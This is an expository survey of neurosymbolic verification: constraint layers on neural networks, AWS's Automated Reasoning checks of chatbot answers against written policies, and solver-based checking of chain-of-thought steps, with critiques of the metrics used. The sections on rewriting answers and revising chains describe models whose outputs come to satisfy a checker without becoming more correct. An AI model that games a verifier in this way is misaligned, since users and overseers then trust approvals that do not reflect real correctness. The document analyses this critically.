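Even a sensible order can go wrong on a particular picture. Suppose glare lowers the valve network's output to 0.55, while the gauge network gives G only 0.01. With V first, CASPER keeps the uncertain prediction of an open valve and overrides the very confident gauge prediction. The networks give the resulting combination a probability of 0.0055. SPL compares whole combinations, so it would choose a closed valve and a gauge at zero, which has a probability of 0.4455.

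### The cost of compilation

Eliminating an output can create many new clauses. If ten clauses contain X and ten contain ¬X, resolution replaces these 20 clauses with up to 100, and the next elimination starts from the longer list. For r clauses and n outputs with at most k values each, *Casper* gives a bound on the compilation time that is proportional to:

(r + n) × k^(w + 1)

The exponent of k depends on w, the largest number of earlier outputs that the compiler must consider together when it eliminates an output. Suppose a plant has a pump and 20 gauges, and each gauge shares a rule with the pump but not with the other gauges. If the pump comes last in the order, the compiler eliminates it first and may have to link all 20 gauges. If it does, w is 20, and for true-or-false outputs the exponent is about two million. If the pump comes first, w is 1 and the exponent is only 4. The order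 that needs the least computation to compile may not be the one that puts the most reliable network first.

No choice of order makes every set of rules easy to compile. Compiling the rules also determines whether they are satisfiable, so a method that was always fast would solve an NP-complete problem quickly. Buleshnyi and colleagues ran into this limit with a related layer for rules about real numbers, whose compilation timed out on tasks with more than two clauses per output. Because the rules are compiled in advance, the designer discovers such a failure before the network goes into service.

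Using a finished layer is much easier. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, packaged the CCN+ method for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The user supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one clause per line. With V as output 0 and G as output 1, the file for the valve is:

```
not y_0 or y_1
```

Users can train a network with the layer or use it to correct the outputs of a finished network they can't modify. Stoian and colleagues report that training with their layers raised scores from 0.225 to 0.241 for predicting gene functions, from 0.288 to 0.303 on ROAD-R, and from 0.430 to 0.458 for generating realistic tables of data. These improvements are modest next to the complete removal of violations, though the researchers call them major.

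### Valid paths and cheapest paths

CASPER's hardest test uses maps from the computer game Warcraft II. A network receives a picture of a square grid and has to predict the cheapest path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Crossing a cell costs between 0.8 for grass and 9.2 for water. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the grid and reaches the goal, and optimal if no valid path costs less. *Casper* compares a standard image network with versions that use the layer during training, at run time or both:

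| Use of CASPER | 12×12 valid | 12×12 optimal | 30×30 valid | 30×30 optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| run time only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from using the layer at run time. On the small grids, training with it as well adds only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. A designer can therefore add the layer to an existing network without retraining it. A network trained with the layer but run without it did about as badly as one that never had the layer, so it had not learned to produce valid paths by itself.

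Of the layers with a guarantee, only CASPER could handle the large grids within the time limit of five seconds per training example. CCN+ could handle the small grids, where 74.2% of its paths were optimal, and SPL timed out on both sizes. CASPER's success also depended on how the researchers wrote the rules. They described a path as a sequence of steps in which each cell depends only on the one before, so w is 1. These rules allow a path to cross itself, so a separate program removes the loops afterwards.

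The layer ensures that a route is complete but does not compare routes by total weight. On the large grids, it raised the share of valid paths from 6.4% to 100%, but the share of optimal paths only from 5.1% to 12.1%. About 60% of the valid paths had a total weight more than 10% above that of the best path. Without the layer, the network already classified 97.5% of the links between neighbouring cells correctly, but a single wrong link can break a path. With the layer, link accuracy fell slightly, to 97.1%.

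The layer also made validity useless as a sign of quality. Without the layer, about four in five of the network's valid paths on the large grids were optimal, because it rarely produced a connected path unless it had read the map well. With the layer, every path was valid, but only about one in eight was optimal. A separate check of the same rules would pass every path, so a user who wants to know which ones to trust has to look at the network's outputs before the layer corrects them.

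The same gap appears in another *Casper* test, where a network reads pictures of digits and predicts their sum. The rule requires the predicted sum to equal the total of the digits as the network read them. With 16 digits, adding the layer at run time raised the share of correct sums from 4.3% to 84.0%. With 256 digits, the share rose only from 0.8% to 7.8%, although every answer obeyed the rule. The network read nearly 99% of individual digits correctly, but a long sum almost always contained a misread digit, and the rule provides no way to tell which one.

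For path-finding, it may work better to have the network estimate the cost of each cell and let a standard shortest-path program choose the path. The program would always return a valid path with the lowest total estimated cost. *Casper* leaves such methods out of the comparison because they solve a different version of the task, but a designer who only wants good paths has no reason to exclude them.

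Buleshnyi and colleagues found that a correcting layer can reduce accuracy. They compared a plain network with three alternatives on artificial tasks with true-or-false outputs. One added CCN+, and another used a solver to find the permitted answer that changed the fewest outputs. The third was a sequential network that predicted each output from the earlier ones, without being given the rules.

| Method | Change in accuracy, 2 clauses per output | Change in accuracy, 4 clauses per output | Guarantee |
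|---|---|---|---|
| CCN+ | +1.02 points | −1.58 points | yes |
| solver repair | +3.86 points | +1.60 points | yes |
| sequential network | +7.48 points | +3.14 points | no |

The CCN+ changes are small enough to be chance, but with 16,000 training examples it lost 1.31 points, about twice the standard error. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest the cause is that CCN+ corrects outputs one at a time, while the solver corrects them all together. The sequential network broke the rules in only 1.12% of cases with two clauses per output and in none with four. It had learned most of the structure from examples, which helped it find the right answer as well as a permitted one. The researchers suggest adding solver repair to this network, which would guarantee that its outputs follow the rules.

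All these tests use rules that hold for every example. To ensure this for ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that every labelled box satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. V→G has not been shown to hold in every case, and it fails when the tank is empty. The valve is then open with the gauge at zero, which is the only combination the layer can never output.

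## Checking a chatbot's answer against a written policy

A constraint layer needs a network with a fixed list of outputs, but a chatbot produces free text, and the rules it should follow are often in a document written for people, such as an airline's refund policy. Both must be translated into formulas before a solver can compare them. Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses language models for the translation and a solver for the comparison. AWS released a preview in December 2024 and the full service in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how ARc works and how well it did in tests. A later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, repeats the main test on a slightly larger dataset.

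### From a document to typed rules

ARc processes the policy document once, before any customer asks a question. A program splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes them as variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. If the syntax is wrong, the model gets the error message and tries again. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so the program then compares lists of numbers that represent the variables' meanings and merges variables whose lists are close. The finished set of variables and rules is called the policy model. An and colleagues built a policy model with 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

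Every variable has a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one value from a list. The product documentation, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, gives this rule about parental leave:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

SMT-LIB puts the arrow first, so the rule means that a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible. Each variable also has a plain-English description, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" to 24. The choice of type can also cause a contradiction, for example when "veteran" and "teacher" are two values of one list and a customer is both.

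### From an answer to a verdict

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into pairs of a premise P and a conclusion C. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that the employee is eligible. Then P is "isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is 18", and C is "eligibleForParentalLeave is true".

In the standard set-up, three models translate the same text separately, and a solver compares the results. A translation supports a pair if it entails P→C and does not entail ¬P. Without the second condition, a translation in which the valve is closed would support V→G, although it contains nothing about the gauge. The pair's confidence score is the share of translations that support it. If two translations support the conclusion that a visitor may not enter a park and the third supports the conclusion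 that the visitor may, ARc gives the two pairs scores of 2/3 and 1/3. By default it accepts only a score of 3/3.

The solver then tests each accepted pair against the policy model M in the order shown in this table. The examples use V→F and F→G as the policy.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M entails ¬P | "The valve is open and the gauge reads zero, so water is flowing." |
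| Invalid | M and P entail ¬C | "The valve is open, so the gauge reads zero." |
| Valid | M and P entail C | "The valve is open, so the gauge reads above zero." |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor ¬C | "The gauge reads above zero, so the valve is open." |

The test for Valid uses conditional proof. By showing that C follows from M and P, the solver establishes that M alone entails P→C. The test does not check whether P is true, so ARc would approve the answer about parental leave even if the employee had started last week and lied about their start date.

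Impossible has to come first because of explosion: if M rules out P, the pair also meets the conditions for both Valid and Invalid.

Three more verdicts cover checks that fail before the solver reaches a result: NoTranslations, when the text doesn't fit the policy's variables; TooComplex, when the text or its translation is too long; and TranslationAmbiguous, when the models' translations disagree. If an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of their verdicts.

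ARc also returns the rules responsible for a Valid, Invalid or Impossible verdict. In *The cure?* (2025), the consultancy tecRacer tried the service with an invented insurer that covers attacks by mythical creatures. The chatbot answered that basic insurance does not cover 51 zombies, and ARc returned two rules that support this answer: more than 50 zombies make a "zombie apocalypse event", and property has no protection in such an event. The proof chains the two rules as hypothetical syllogism chains V→F and F→G.

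A Satisfiable verdict comes with two scenarios, one where the answer is right and one where it is wrong. Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. The low-season fee is $37.50. A 40% discount and a $10 processing fee bring it to $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents more than the senior has. But visitors can also pay part of the fee in credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of credit. Using credits cuts the discount to 25% and raises the fee to $38.125 before tax. The senior can cover this with 15 credits, bought for $9, and $23.125 in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer correct because they assumed that credits would make the visit more expensive.

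The solver did better than the models here, though its verdict of "Satisfiable" is lenient. Someone who asks "Can I visit the park?" probably wants to know whether there is any way to pay, and if so, the chatbot's "no" is wrong. ARc's rules can't express "there is a way", so ARc treats the use of credits as a missing fact.

### A right answer that comes back Impossible

Bayless and colleagues also tested ARc on an airline's refund policy. One question came from a passenger who did not travel on a flight that operated, because the airline had denied them boarding. The chatbot replied that the passenger could have a refund, as the policy provides, and ARc returned Impossible.

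Let O mean "the flight operated", N "the passenger did not travel", D "the airline denied boarding" and R "the passenger is eligible for a refund". The policy model contained two rules that clash:

1. (O ∧ N)→¬R
2. D→R

If we assume the premise O ∧ N ∧ D, rule 1 gives ¬R and rule 2 gives R. Discharging the assumption gives two conditionals, (O ∧ N ∧ D) → ¬R and (O ∧ N ∧ D) → R. Both can be true only if O ∧ N ∧ D is false, so the policy model entails that no passenger satisfies O, N and D together.

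As with the rule from the wrong gauge's manual, the clash appears only when the solver also receives a premise. It arose because the document states a broad rule early and lists the exceptions much later, and the language model translated the rule without them. The repair, as for the open bypass, is to write the exception into the rule. Rule 1 then becomes (O ∧ N ∧ ¬D)→¬R, and the answer is Valid.

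### What 99% soundness measures

The main test uses ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under stated conditions. Bayless and colleagues turned some of the correct answers into faulty ones by removing a condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory conditions. The result, ConditionalQA-logic, has 349 correct answers and 173 others. ARc judged each one three times, which makes 1,566 decisions, using policy models that no person had reviewed. When all three translations had to agree, the results were:

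| | Approved as Valid | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 163 | 884 | 1,047 |
| Other answers | 13 | 506 | 519 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- Soundness is 1 − 13/1,566 = 99.2%.
- Precision is 163/(163 + 13) = 92.6%.
- Recall is 163/1,047 = 15.6%.

This soundness figure is one minus the wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, including the 1,390 in which ARc approved nothing, so it differs from soundness in logic. A checker that never approved an answer would score 100%. A checker that approved one answer in 40 at random would wrongly approve about 13 of the 519 answers that shouldn't be approved, and would score 99.2%, the same as ARc. Only 67% of the random checker's approvals would be correct, so ARc's approvals do carry information, but the soundness figure doesn't show this.

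Bayless and colleagues add to the confusion by describing soundness as the probability that content classified as valid is valid. That is the definition of precision, and by that measure about one approval in 14 was wrong. In the later version, they define soundness correctly and concede that it rewards abstention, so readers also need to see recall. They defend using it because a company whose chatbot handles thousands of requests a day wants to know how many of them will end in a wrong approval. At the first version's rates, 10,000 requests would produce about 1,120 approvals, 83 of them wrong. The operator may care most about the 83 wrong approvals in 10,000 requests, but a customer who has just received an approved answer needs to know what share of the 1,120 approvals are wrong.

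An and colleagues report 169 right and 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%, a precision of 94.4% and a recall of 14.9%. The number of errors is small in both versions. A target of 99% allows 15 wrong approvals in the first test, and 13 occurred. Because each question occurs three times, those 13 may come from as few as five questions.

Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If ARc approved the same shares of correct and faulty answers as in the first test, its precision would be about 98% for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and 86% for one that is right half the time.

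### Language-model judges and other solvers

The obvious alternative is to give a language model the policy and the answer and ask it for a verdict. An and colleagues compared ARc with such judges, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with two older systems that translate text for a solver, Logic-LM and LINC:

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
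| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge, extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

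ARc has higher soundness than all the judges, but its precision is only slightly higher than that of the single judge with extended reasoning. ARc's approvals were right 94.4% of the time and the judge's 92.7%, and the judge approved nearly four times as many correct answers. LINC has the best soundness and precision in the table, partly because it failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases and so could not approve them. Logic-LM failed on 1,149.

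The evidence for redundant translation is also mixed. In the later test, requiring three translations to agree raised precision from 92.2% to 94.4%. In the first test, it lowered precision from 93.8% to 92.6%, and soundness rose only because ARc approved about half as many answers. ARc missed 72% of correct answers even with a single translation, so disagreement between translations is not the main reason for its low recall.

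In another comparison on the first dataset, three judges received ARc's extracted rules instead of the policy document. Their precision was 93.5% and their recall was 24.7%, both higher than ARc's. So at least some of the benefit may come from the extracted rules, regardless of which program applies them.

ARc's clearer advantage is that people can audit its verdicts. It returns the formulas and rules it used, so anyone with a theorem prover can derive the verdict again. A judge returns a prose explanation, which can be fluent and wrong, as the park example shows.

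### Vetting the policy model

ARc has several tools for finding faults in a policy model before it goes into service. One program checks for unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read each rule as an "if … then …" sentence. A template produces these sentences, so no language model can garble them. A report links every rule to the statements in the document that support it. Users can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, but a failed test may be due to either the rules or the translation of the question. To find out which, users can have a solver generate scenarios directly from the rules. These scenarios need no translation, so if an expert disagrees with a verdict, the fault must be in the rules.

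Bayless and colleagues tried this on the airline policy, which belongs to Ryanair. They wrote 62 tests, 44 of them with correct answers, and ran them before and after people had revised the policy model:

| Policy model | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vetted | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Vetted | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 45.5% |

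Some of the revisions required deciding what the airline meant. The policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but is unclear about whether a passenger who travelled anyway can claim the refund. Only someone with authority over the policy can resolve this ambiguity, though a language model can detect it.

Soundness rose to 100% because ARc no longer wrongly approved two answers. Only 18 of the tests had answers that ARc should not approve, and a checker that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. The reviewers also held back only about a third of the tests, and ran some of the others while they revised the rules. The gain in recall is better supported, since it comes from nine more approvals. But even after the reviewers' several hours of work, ARc did not approve 24 of the 44 correct answers.

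### Rewriting an answer until it passes

An answer that ARc doesn't approve can go to a person or back to the chatbot. In a test with policies from six businesses, An and colleagues had a language model revise its answers using ARc's feedback. After three rounds, the share that ARc found Valid had risen from 9% to 46%. Success within five rounds depended on the first verdict:

| First verdict | Answers that became Valid |
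|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

The chatbot can add a missing condition to a Satisfiable answer, but no rewording will repair clashing rules like those about denied boarding.

ARc itself checked the revised answers, so the rising share of Valid answers doesn't establish that they were right. On ConditionalQA-logic, ten rounds of revision raised the number of Valid answers from 55 to 123, but the reported figures imply that a panel of three language-model judges rejected roughly 50 of the 123. The panel is strict and also rejects many correct answers. Still, a chatbot that keeps rewriting until a checker approves may learn to satisfy the checker without improving the answer. ARc was less prone to this than its rivals on 14 questions that the documents do not answer. It approved a revised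 answer to one of them, while the panel approved answers to nine and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

### The proof and the translation

AWS's public claims are much stronger than these results. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) says the tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". The announcement of the full service, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), contrasts them with probabilistic methods and promises "provable assurance". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" and "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

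The Sydney announcement doesn't define its 99% accuracy figure. The closest published figure is soundness. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right, which was (163 + 506)/1,566 = 42.7% in the first test. ARc detected 15.6% of the correct responses.

An approved answer is right only if the rules match the policy, the formulas match the question and answer, and the conclusion follows from the rules and the premise. The solver proves the third condition. For the first two, researchers can only measure how often they hold in test examples, and the results apply to examples of that kind. If the solver worked correctly, each of the 13 wrong approvals must have come from a faulty rule, a faulty translation or a mistake in the benchmark's labels.

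AWS is more careful in its technical documentation than in its announcements. It warns that the translation step "may contain errors" and limits the guarantee to cases where the translation is correct. But its reference page for programmers, *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, defines a Valid finding as one whose claims are definitively true, "with no possible alternative interpretations". A confidence score of 1.0 can't support that definition, because it means only that three models agreed. All three read the same text and variable descriptions, so a misleading description can lead them to the same mistake.

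*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) reports this limit in a different check on translations. A language model translates a legal rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, translations that failed the test had drifted from the original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed, as judged by a separate language model. The test is therefore useful, but the paper treats equivalence as necessary and not sufficient for a faithful translation, because both formulas can contain the same error.

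There is little outside evidence on how often a solver's approval rests on a bad translation. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examined 50 reasoning steps that had passed a solver's entailment check and found that 46 had been translated faithfully. The 8% error rate may not apply to ARc, because the study used logic puzzles and one older model, o3-mini, and newer models probably translate better. tecRacer tested ARc itself, but only informally. When it reran the question about 51 zombies with "held" instead of "hold", the verdict changed from Valid to TranslationAmbiguous. That is a safe way to fail, but the verdict depended on which translations the language models produced.

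A correct translation may also be incomplete. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, ARc may return Valid for the claim. It will probably list the words about the fake note as untranslated. ARc only reports its findings and does not block anything, so the application has to check that list.

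In December 2026, AWS extended automated reasoning from checking chatbots' answers to checking AI agents' actions. AWS Greenlight blocks tool calls that violate a company's policies, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). A tool call is an AI agent's request to other software, for example to issue a refund. It usually names a function and its inputs, so it should need less translation into logic than a paragraph of prose, though someone still has to formalize the company's rules correctly.

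*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, arguing for Greenlight on the grounds that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. The chance is closer to 37% (0.999^1000). ARc's rate of wrong approvals in the later test was six times as high, at 0.6% of decisions. At that rate, 1,000 decisions would include about six wrong approvals, and the chance of none would be well under 1%.

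## Checking a language model's reasoning step by step

ARc checks a chatbot's answer. Many language models first write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, and a flawed chain can still end in a right answer. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, collected 5,194 reasoning steps and labelled each as valid or invalid. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, 51% to 67% of the steps were valid, depending on the model that wrote them. In chains with right answers, the share was only slightly higher, at 53% to 72%.

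These chains came from older Llama and Mixtral models, but more recent work found a similar pattern. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used formal tools to check individual steps. The tools disproved 39.3% of steps in chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones. Some of the disproved steps may have been right but badly translated into formal language.

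### The VeriCoT loop

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a program, VeriCoT, that checks a finished chain one step at a time. It uses first-order logic, which adds objects and phrases such as "for every person" to the connectives of propositional logic. For each step:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If several attempts fail, the step counts as untranslatable.
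2. The solver Z3 tests whether the formulas established so far contradict the new one. If they do, the step counts as a contradiction.
3. If they don't, the solver tests whether they entail it. If so, the step joins the established formulas.
4. If the step is undetermined, a language model suggests premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that conflict with the established formulas, and tests for entailment again. If the step still doesn't follow, it counts as ungrounded.

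A chain passes if every step follows. In Feng and colleagues' example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the chain | Premise that the model supplies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | the question |
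| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | the document |
| Charlie qualifies | none | follows from the earlier steps |

The second step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third follows because the document's rule covers everyone under 21, which includes everyone aged 18 or younger. The last step follows by modus ponens.

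With the premise in the table, VeriCoT would not have reported a contradiction if the second step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", although Feng and colleagues say it would. The premise sets only an upper limit of 18, so a ten-year-old Charlie would satisfy both statements. The solver would find the step undetermined, and VeriCoT would look for a premise to support it. A contradiction also requires a lower limit, such as "a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one", which makes Charlie at least 17.

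### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three datasets: ProofWriter (artificial puzzles about facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (US tax law cases). The fourth column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Right answers among those that pass | Right answers among those that fail | Right answers overall |
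|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, a pass is strong evidence that the answer is right. The evidence is much weaker on BioASQ and SARA, where only about 86 and 56 chains passed, so the gaps of four and eight points in accuracy between passing and failing chains could be due to chance. All these figures measure whether the final answers were right, and nobody checked by hand whether the steps in the passing chains were valid.

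Most failures were ungrounded steps. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the task was to prove that a mouse visits a rabbit. The reasoning chain correctly linked three rules: the mouse eats the tiger, so the tiger visits the mouse, so the mouse is big, so it visits the rabbit. But the chain also contained the claim that nothing else in the puzzle eats anything. VeriCoT labeled this claim ungrounded, but it is false, because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. The solver missed the contradiction because VeriCoT loads only the premises that a step seems to need, and it had not loaded that one.

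VeriCoT can also send its findings back to the model and ask for a new chain. On ProofWriter, this raised the share of passing chains from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. About 78% of the newly passing chains had right answers, compared with 94.1% of those that passed the first time. Chains that passed only after revision were therefore only slightly more likely to have right answers than unchecked chains. This resembles the result for the chatbot answers that ARc sent back for rewriting.

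### Premises that assume the conclusion

In the first row of the Charlie table, the premise and the step are identical. This is harmless here because the question contains the statement. But a model could support any step by supplying the step itself as a premise.

A solver can't prevent a model from justifying an undetermined step with an added premise, because a suitable premise always exists. Let K be everything established so far and S a step that K neither entails nor contradicts. The premise K→S is consistent with K, and together they entail S. By the deduction theorem, it is also the weakest such premise, since any other premise that entails S together with K must entail K→S. If a chain has established only that the valve is open (V), and the next step is that the gauge reads above zero (G), the premise V→G is enough to derive it, whether or not that premise is true of the actual plumbing.

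As a safeguard, VeriCoT uses a language model again, this time as a judge. The judge checks whether the source contains each premise attributed to it, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable and necessary.

| Judge's verdict | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the premise | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Common-sense premise is acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
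| Common-sense premise is necessary | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

Feng and colleagues take these scores as a sign of high quality, but the judge rejected about one common-sense premise in six on the tax cases, and a chain may need several. If a chain uses five premises, each with an independent 93.5% chance of being supported, all five are supported only 71% of the time. The judge may also miss the same errors as the first model. A premise of the form K→S looks plausible whenever the step does, so a judge that would accept a bad step will probably accept the premise too.

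The loop is still useful to a person who reads its output. Without generated premises, only 3.3% of ProofWriter chains and 0.6% of SARA chains passed, because ordinary reasoning leaves so many premises unstated. VeriCoT lists the missing premises in plain sentences, which a tax lawyer can check faster than a page of argument.

### Checking before the next step

VeriCoT starts work when the chain is complete, by which time a mistake in step 2 may have spoiled everything after it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to divide a step into the facts it uses, any background knowledge, and one new conclusion. Another model translates these parts, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. The step then gets a score:

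score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the facts come from the given premises, the background knowledge is acceptable and everything is consistent; otherwise it is 0. To guard against circular reasoning, a step also gets 0 for fidelity if its facts include the claim to be proved. Verification is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion, 0 if it disproves it or the translation fails, and between 0 and 1 if the solver can't decide. The weight λ sets the balance between fidelity and verification.

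LogicTrack accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the average for the chain is at least 0.5. Otherwise the model gets a report of the fault and tries again. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack keeps the better one, so a finished chain can contain steps that never passed.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of problems. Three of the models show the range:

| Model | Right answers, without and with LogicTrack | Right answers with every step verified |
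|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |

Across all seven, the method raised right answers by an average of 2.9 points and right answers with fully verified chains by 17, so it improved the chains much more than the answers. Even in the best case, fewer than half the problems ended with a right answer and a fully verified chain. With Gemini, the share of unverified steps rose on three of the eight sets, including the tax cases. GPT-4o-mini did all the translating and judging under instructions to be lenient, so "verified" is a fairly loose standard.

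Hu and colleagues also trained models on chains in which a special marker and a correction follow a mistake, hoping the models would learn to check themselves. Llama's share of right answers rose to 68.1%, higher than with the solver, but 45% of its steps failed verification, compared with 42% before any training. One published chain from a trained Qwen model lists the claim to be proved among the premises of its last step, which LogicTrack's rule forbids.

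### Parsing sentences instead of translating them

Sadeddine and Suchanek's system, VANESSA, builds formulas with a grammatical parser and hand-written patterns instead of asking a language model for them. The parser and patterns find words such as "and", "or", "if" and "every". The text between these words stays whole, so "Alex plays football" becomes a single atom. A deductive reasoner then looks for a proof.

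The proof often fails because two atoms differ in wording, since people rarely repeat themselves word for word. VANESSA can therefore use a language model to check whether one short sentence entails another. If "Alex plays football" entails "Alex does sports", VANESSA adds "if Alex plays football, then Alex does sports" to the premises.

VANESSA's reasoner restricts conditional proof. In classical logic, once B is established, A→B follows for any A, which permits "if all pigs can fly, then the Earth revolves around the Sun". VANESSA accepts A→B only if the proof of B needs A. It puts a similar limit on proof by contradiction, so that conflicting premises don't prove everything. The restrictions only remove proofs, so the system stays sound but is no longer complete. Replacing this reasoner with a conventional solver lowered precision on the FOLIO chains from 74–81% to 56–69%.

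The table gives each method's precision and recall in accepting steps as valid, on FOLIO chains from three models.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| VANESSA, identical wording only | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 judging entailment | 74–81% | 60–69% |
| LINC (language model translates, prover checks) | 83–87% | 48–55% |
| Llama 3 alone | 60–74% | 88–95% |

Without a language model, VANESSA is rarely wrong when it accepts a step, but it accepts at most about a quarter of valid steps. On EntailmentBank, where the wording varies more, it accepts 4%. Adding the language model more than doubles recall on FOLIO but also reintroduces errors. One accepted step had the premises "All professional tennis players are athletes" and "Djokovic is an athlete", and concluded that Djokovic is a professional tennis player. This is invalid for the same reason that G doesn't entail V.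 Llama 3 had judged that the second premise alone entails the conclusion, probably because the conclusion is true.

Sadeddine and Suchanek later adapted VANESSA to answer questions directly, in *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*. The adapted version marks the lines of its proof that rest on a language model's judgement, so a reader has to check only those lines. A 14-line proof that Lisa is fond of chocolate has four of them, including the step from "Lisa is the biggest tomato lover I know" to "Lisa is a person who likes eating tomatoes".

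The quality of the sentence matching limits the approach, even when the logic is simple. On a set of questions that need hypothetical syllogism, VANESSA with Llama 3 was right 46% of the time, below the 50% it would have scored by always answering "unknown".

### Naming the rule and rewarding valid steps

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the reasoning may hardly improve. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on true-or-false logic problems. Right answers rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share that also had sound reasoning, according to a language-model judge, rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%.

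Their alternative, PRoSFI, makes the model write each inference as a short record with a named rule. For the valve, with the two rules labelled h1 and h2, a record would look like this:

```
id: s1
rule: hypothetical syllogism
dependencies: [h1, h2]
conclusion: V → G
```

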